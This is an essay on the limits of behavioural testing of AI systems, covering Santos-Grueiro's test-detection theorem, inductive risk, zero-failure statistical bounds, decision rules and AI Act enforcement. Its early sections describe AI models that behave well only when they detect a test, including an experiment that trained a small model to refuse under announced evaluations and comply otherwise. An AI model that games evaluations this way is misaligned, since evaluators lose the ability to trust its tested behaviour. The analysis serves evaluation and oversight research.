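Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated robot that must cross a grid without falling into lava. Blue guardrails always surround the bridge in tests but are missing half the time in use. One version of the robot always steers away from the lava, while the other takes a dangerous shortcut when it sees too few guardrails. Across 100,000 simulated runs of each, the first version failed 0.009% of the time in tests and 0.024% in use, while the second failed 0.008% of the time in tests and 48.4% in use.

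The theorem's logic is sound, but its third assumption already contains nearly all of its conclusion, that no test in the set can separate the two hypotheses. Any finite evidence leaves some hypotheses unseparated. A thermometer that has been right at every temperature anyone has tried could be wrong at the next one. AI systems are different because the untested cases may be precisely those in which the system detects no test, so adding more recognisable tests doesn't reduce the danger.

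The theorem also concerns certainty about one hypothesis, and tests can be valuable without providing certainty. Suppose a tester initially assigns a 70% probability that a system always behaves well, 10% that it behaves well only when it detects a test, and 20% that it behaves badly everywhere. A long series of clean tests practically rules out the last possibility. The ratio between the other two stays at 7 to 1, so their probabilities rise to 87.5% and 12.5%. The tester is now considerably more confident in the system, but no number of further tests of this kind will raise that confidence above 87.5%.

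By Nozick's condition, she would not know that the system always behaves well, even if it does, because she would have believed the same of the system that detects tests. A reliabilist could say that she does know, if training hardly ever produces systems that detect tests. Either way, much depends on how common those systems are, which the theorem does not establish.

Santos-Grueiro built a model that behaves differently when told it is being tested, which shows that such models can exist. He trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, to answer "refuse" when its instructions announced an evaluation and "comply" when they announced real use. With the exact instructions from training, it was right every time on new requests. When he reworded the instructions, it gave the intended answer in only 459 of 2,880 cases. It even answered "refuse" slightly more often when the reworded instructions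 meant real use (501 times) than when they meant a test (458 times). The model had learned to respond to particular wording rather than to the difference between tests and real use. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training would accidentally produce a model that makes this distinction reliably.

### Narrowing the possibilities

Testers can check the third assumption by changing the test conditions. In the lava example, the guardrails are missing in half of the second robot's runs in use. Nearly all its failures must occur in those runs, so it fails in about 97% of them. A tester who removed the guardrails from a single layout would very probably have seen it fail. Testers of a language model can similarly remove the features that distinguish tests from real use, and can reuse real tasks as Souly and colleagues did.

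Santos-Grueiro also proves a result that supports this approach. Let I be the amount of information that everything the system can observe provides about whether it is in a test or in use, assuming that both are equally likely beforehand. The difference V between its behaviour in tests and in use is then limited by

V ≤ √(2I).

If a test contains no cues that distinguish it from real use, I is zero and the system must behave the same in both. If the cues would let an ideal observer guess correctly 62% of the time, I is about 0.029 nats and V is at most 0.24, so a system that never misbehaved in tests could misbehave in up to 24% of real uses. To lower that limit to 1%, the testers would have to make the tests so realistic that an ideal observer was right only about 50.5% of the time.

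Testers can't establish that a model is unable to recognise tests by asking it to spot them. Its answers show only the minimum it can recognise, and a later model, or the same one with better prompts, may recognise more. Showing that a model can't recognise a test requires the same kind of evidence as any other claim of inability.

Observing a system in real use avoids the need to imitate real conditions. If reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen real sessions and find no misbehaviour, the true rate is probably below 0.1%. This also applies to a system that detects tests, as long as it can't tell which sessions reviewers will read. Evidence from inside the model could also help if it distinguished two systems that behave alike.

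Evidence from use also has gaps. A system that handles a million sessions a day could misbehave in almost 1,000 of them and still have a misbehaviour rate below 0.1%. Reviewers may miss subtle sabotage because it can look like an honest mistake. The sessions they read cover only the work people have given the system so far, so they reveal little about how it will behave when someone first puts it in charge of something more important.

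## How the stakes change the evidence a claim needs

Finding no errors in 3,000 randomly chosen sessions may be plenty of evidence for a system that recommends films and far from enough for one that sets drug doses in a hospital. The evidence is equally strong in both cases, but a dosing mistake does much more harm.

### Drugs and belt buckles

Philosophers call the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*. Carl Hempel introduced the term in 1965, but the best-known argument about it is in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953). No evidence proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we want to be surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient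 than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner concluded that scientists have to make ethical judgments as part of their scientific work.

A simple calculation puts numbers on this. Let p be the probability that a system is safe, B the benefit of using it if it is safe, and L the loss from using it if it isn't. If not using it brings neither benefit nor loss, using it is better on average when

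pB > (1 − p)L, or equivalently p > L / (L + B).

If the loss is as large as the benefit, a probability just above 50% is enough. If the loss is 99 times as large, the probability has to be above 99%.

### Leaving the decision to someone else

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and let other people decide what to do. Suppose tests make it probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. A doctor might rightly refuse to give it to a child while a vet rightly gives it to a pet monkey. A scientist who simply declares the vaccine safe or unsafe can't serve them both, but one who reports a probability lets each of them weigh the consequences of being wrong.

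This is good advice for benchmark makers, because they can't know everyone who will use their scores. But Rudner had anticipated the reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 95% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 95%. Jeffrey answered that she needn't accept that hypothesis either, though he considered the objection one of the strongest against his view.

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, gives the more practical answer that scientists take risks long before they have a probability to report. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of cancer in rats that had swallowed dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Other experts examined the same slides of rat livers in 1980 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours. The seven pathologists in 1990 disagreed so often that they settled cases by majority vote. Calling every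 borderline growth harmless makes dioxin look safer and could lead to lax regulation, while calling them all cancers could burden industry unnecessarily. A regulator who sees only the final cancer rate can't correct for either choice.

People who read an AI agent's transcripts for signs of sabotage face similar choices. If 6 of 300 runs are borderline, a reader could report a sabotage rate of 0% or 2%, depending on whether she counts them. She can partly meet Douglas's objection by publishing the borderline runs, so that others can apply their own standards. But she makes many such choices and can't list them all. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* extends Rudner's conclusion to other ways of communicating results to policymakers. For example, an adviser who has to call a risk "low", "medium" or "high" must decide where each category begins.

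### Can the stakes change what someone knows?

Isaac Levi, another critic of Rudner, objected that deciding what to believe is different from deciding what to do, and that the stakes matter only to the second decision. Some philosophers reject this separation and hold that whether a person knows something can depend on what is at stake for her, a view called *pragmatic encroachment*.

In the standard example, which Jason Stanley adapted from Keith DeRose, Hannah wants to pay a cheque into her bank. On Friday afternoon she sees a long queue and considers coming back on Saturday. She remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. If the deposit isn't urgent, it seems right to say that she knows the bank will be open tomorrow. But if missing the deposit would leave her unable to pay an important bill, it seems right to say that she doesn't know, because banks sometimes change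 their hours. Her evidence is the same in both cases. Defenders of the view explain the difference by arguing that if Hannah knows the bank will be open, she can rely on that when she decides what to do.

The main objection is that this makes knowledge depend on things that have nothing to do with the truth of the belief. Hannah would come to know that the bank opens on Saturdays when someone postponed her bill, although she had learned nothing about the bank. Similarly, two testers could have identical results, yet one might know that a model is reliable while the second does not, only because the second works for a hospital. Critics can say instead that Hannah knows in both cases but should still check when a mistake would be expensive. DeRose himself thinks that the word "know" demands more when more is at stake for the speaker.

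The objection seems strong, but all sides can agree that the hospital needs better evidence before it acts, and that a tester who announces "we know that this model is safe" may mislead readers who have more to lose than she does. She would do better to report how many trials she ran and how high a failure rate is still consistent with the results.

### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Surgeons often have to judge a technique that has caused no complications so far. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends that they learn a rule from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley: if none of n patients had a given complication, we can be 95% confident that its rate is at most about 3/n.

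The rule is easy to derive. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, the probability that n independent trials are all clean is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
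|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |

Three hundred trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 1 in 100, and lowering that bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. Testers can easily run 30,000 short questions, but 30,000 day-long tasks for an agent would be very expensive. A single failure in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so testers would then need about 47,000 trials to reach 1 in 10,000.

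The 95% confidence level is also a choice about how much risk to take. Rudner quoted a statistics textbook as saying that the usual levels have no rigid theoretical justification. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, and 300 clean trials rule out only rates above about 1.5%.

Douglas describes a similar limit in the dioxin study, which had 50 female rats at each dose. Suppose the lowest dose gave cancer to one extra rat in 100. The chance that it would affect none of the 50 is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. A regulator who saw no effect in so small a study might wrongly conclude that the dose was harmless.

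The rule requires independent trials, only two possible outcomes and a constant probability of failure, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary* explains. Benchmarks rarely meet these conditions. For example, 300 trials may consist of 30 scenarios that the tester ran ten times each. If the system behaves the same way each time it runs a scenario, the tester has only 30 independent trials, and the bound is about 10%. The grader also has to recognise failures. If it misses half of them, 300 trials with no recorded failures are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 2%.

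A constant probability is the hardest condition to defend. The failure rate in use will differ from the rate in tests if users bring different tasks or if the system can tell when someone is testing it. Attackers are a further problem because they look for inputs that cause failures instead of drawing inputs at random. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that nobody can directly test whether items are independent draws from one source, and they treat this assumption as a guideline for collecting data.

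### From a score to a decision

Even an accurate failure rate doesn't settle whether to use a system. Freiesleben and Zezulka take from Michael Kane three conditions for a rule that turns scores into decisions:

1. The rule reflects the costs and benefits of the action for the intended goal.
2. It is fair to the relevant groups of people.
3. It has no undesirable effects on the wider system, compared with other rules.

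Suppose a school district decides to adopt any tutoring program that answers 95% of pupils' questions correctly. This rule treats all errors alike, so a program that gives dangerous advice about chemicals could pass as easily as one that gets dates wrong. A program could also pass by answering 98% of questions correctly for nine tenths of the pupils and only 68% for the rest, who might still be learning English. And once companies know the threshold, they may train their programs for the test.

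None of this would make the 95% score inaccurate. A correct score can still lead to a bad decision, so the district can reject a use of the score without disputing the score itself. How a decision rule compares with other rules also matters, because rejecting every program may leave some pupils with no help with their homework.

### Wronged by a reliable system

Decisions such as whether to release a prisoner raise a further objection. American officials make some of these decisions with the help of COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a prisoner is to commit another crime. Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, accept, as Durán does, that a reliable process can justify a belief even if nobody can explain how it works. Their example is an expert bird-watcher who recognises a pink-spotted flycatcher at a glance. She is justified in her belief even though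 she can't describe exactly how she recognised the bird, whereas a novice who guesses correctly is not.

But they deny that reliability is enough to justify a decision that can seriously harm someone. The person must also be able to challenge the decision, and somebody must be answerable for it. A prisoner has no way to add circumstances that the program didn't take into account. The program's output can support a claim about how many of 10,000 similar prisoners the police will arrest again, but it doesn't show why this one would be among them.

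As a remedy, Smart and colleagues propose a "wrapper" of human procedures around the program, which might include a hearing before a judge who can set the score aside. No one has to explain the program's internal workings, since the prisoner can dispute the decision by presenting new facts.

Suppose judges alone would wrongly keep 100 of 1,000 prisoners in jail, and a more accurate program would wrongly keep 50. That is a strong reason to use the program, but it doesn't justify denying those 50 a hearing, which might free some of them. So the program's decisions should be contestable as well as reliable. The procedures for contesting them also have to work in practice, because a hearing is worth little if the judge always follows the score.

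### What governments ask of tests

Policymakers often meet a benchmark score as part of a company's claim about its product. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) recommends three questions for checking such claims:

1. What exactly is the company claiming?
2. What did it actually test?
3. Do the two match?

The guide's main example is the science test GPQA, which companies use to support claims about reasoning. The test doesn't match the claim, because reasoning involves much more than choosing correct answers to science questions. A claim that a model can serve as a calculator is easier to support, since testers can measure its accuracy at arithmetic directly. But even a claim that matches its test may need more evidence for some uses than for others. An error rate of 1 in 1,000 might be acceptable for checking a restaurant bill but not for a bank's accounts.

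European Union officials can now evaluate general-purpose AI models themselves instead of relying on a company's own tests. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the European Commission's AI Office gained this power on 2 August 2026, along with powers to demand technical documents from providers, order corrective steps and impose fines. Providers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks, biological incidents and loss of control.

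The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, some of them concerned independent evaluations, and the office can evaluate a model itself if the information it gets is insufficient. Its evaluation unit has only 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, although a panel of 60 independent experts supports enforcement. Independent testing protects against a company that chooses flattering tests, but it doesn't remove the limits on what any test can show.

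*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) examines those limits. It compares the access to a model that 21 laws, guidelines and other frameworks each seem to assume with the access that outside testers usually get, and calls the difference the "audit gap". It argues that tests of behaviour are often adequate for showing that a model has some capability or that its bias stays within set limits. But such tests can't verify the absence of hidden objectives, since a model that conceals them can pass the same tests, as in Santos-Grueiro's theorem.

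The argument is sound about hidden objectives, but it is less clear that governments demand proof of their absence. California's SB 53, for example, requires developers to submit a report on how they assess catastrophic risks and to report critical incidents within 15 days. Seth and Sankarapu read such a report as presupposing that the developer can establish the absence of hidden objectives, but a developer could instead report honestly what it tested and what it still doesn't know. Seth and Sankarapu also acknowledge that their ratings partly reflect their own judgement, and they checked only 4 of the 21 entries against the original legal texts.

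They propose that laws state what behavioural tests can establish, and that outside testers also get limited evidence from inside the models. One source is a probe of the model's internal activity. In a study they cite, such probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Even so, if one answer in 10,000 were deceptive, about 99 of every 100 flagged answers would be honest, and investigators would have to decide how many false alarms were worth checking.

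### Acting on imperfect tests

Waiting for better evidence can be the wrong decision. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper bounds can backfire when people use them to make decisions. Suppose a hospital's current system fails in 0.5% of cases, and a new one has passed 300 trials without a failure. The upper bound on the new system's failure rate is 1%, so a cautious hospital might keep the old one. But someone who began by treating every failure rate as equally likely would now expect the new system to fail in about 0.33% of cases, and would think it 78% likely to be safer than the old one.

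That calculation depends on the starting assumption, and the paper recommends using whatever relevant information is available instead of treating all failure rates as equally likely. If dozens of similar systems had all failed about 1% of the time, the hospital should seriously consider that the new one may have been lucky. A system with that failure rate passes all 300 trials about 5% of the time.

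Defenders of behavioural tests also point out that regulators of aircraft and medical devices act on probabilities. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers understand much better how those products fail than how AI systems do, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions the products will meet. This is a good reason to give tests of AI systems less weight, but not to ignore them, and Seth and Sankarapu don't suggest that we should.

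Regulators need less testing to justify restricting a model than to declare it safe, because one break-in during a realistic but imperfect test can establish a danger that 300 tests without a break-in can't rule out. In July 2026, an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which wants the European Commission to use its powers early, thinks regulators should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models instead of waiting for a major incident (quoted in Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

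When more testing can't raise confidence enough, people can still limit the harm from mistakes. Suppose a company can't get above 87.5% confidence that its system behaves well, like the earlier tester who couldn't rule out a system that detects tests. At that confidence, using the system makes sense if the possible loss is less than seven times the benefit. If the loss would be 50 times the benefit, the company would need 98% confidence. But suppose the company has a person approve every payment and keeps the system away from customer records, and this cuts the loss to five times the benefit without reducing the benefit much. The company then needs only 83% confidence, so its existing evidence is enough.

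This works only if the limits hold and the harm can be contained. A company can reverse a bad payment, but it can't recall a model's weights once others have downloaded them, so it needs much stronger evidence before releasing them.
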